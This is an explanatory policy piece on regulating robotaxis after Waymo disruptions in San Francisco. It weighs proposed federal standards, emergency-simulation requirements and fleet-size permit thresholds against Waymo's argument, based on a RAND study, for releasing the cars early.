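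On 28 July 2026, after the Fourth of July gridlock, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed national standards for robotaxis at an appearance with San Francisco Mayor Lurie. The standards are meant to keep the cars from blocking first responders, driving through active crime scenes and backing up intersections, according to Pho (2026) in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*. They still appear to be only a proposal. In its July letter, NHTSA warned developers about emergency scenes but didn't create new rules either.

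### Proof before expansion

Two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a professor at the Cardozo School of Law, and Smith argued that companies should prove they can handle emergencies before they add more cars. Smart Cities Dive (2025) quotes their paper, in which they argue that officials shouldn't wait for an emergency to find out whether robotaxi companies can meet their obligations. They would require robotaxi companies and firms that supply automated driving for private cars to take part in simulations of different types of emergency.

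Koopman told Reuters, in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, that after the blackout regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center and used to advise NHTSA, wants federal regulation of remote assistance, including back-up staff for a catastrophic failure. Both think a company should need additional permits once its fleet passes a certain size.

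Waymo responded that it was updating a confirmation procedure from its early days. That supports Koopman and Cummings's argument more than it rebuts it, because a permit check at a set fleet size is meant to find procedures that no longer suit a larger fleet before they fail in public.

The company has a stronger reply to the general question of why it doesn't wait until its cars are perfect. It cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that compared releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the study's model, releasing them earlier prevented more harm.

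None of these experts asks for perfection, however, and an emergency exercise takes weeks, not years. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 55 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about one for every 5 million miles. Suppose an exercise delayed 500 extra cars by four weeks, and each would have driven 1,000 miles a week. If average human drivers covered those 2 million miles instead, they would have about 0.4 more serious crashes. That harm is real, but small compared with the harm a fleet could do by blocking ambulances after an earthquake.

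If a regulator set the same permit threshold for every company, say 1,000 cars, it would be too strict for a company whose cars rarely request help and too lax for one whose cars request it at every dark signal. The regulator could instead run an exercise to measure how many simulated cars a company's staff can support, and set that company's limit at that number. A company that wanted a larger fleet could then hire more agents or reduce the number of requests, and repeat the exercise.
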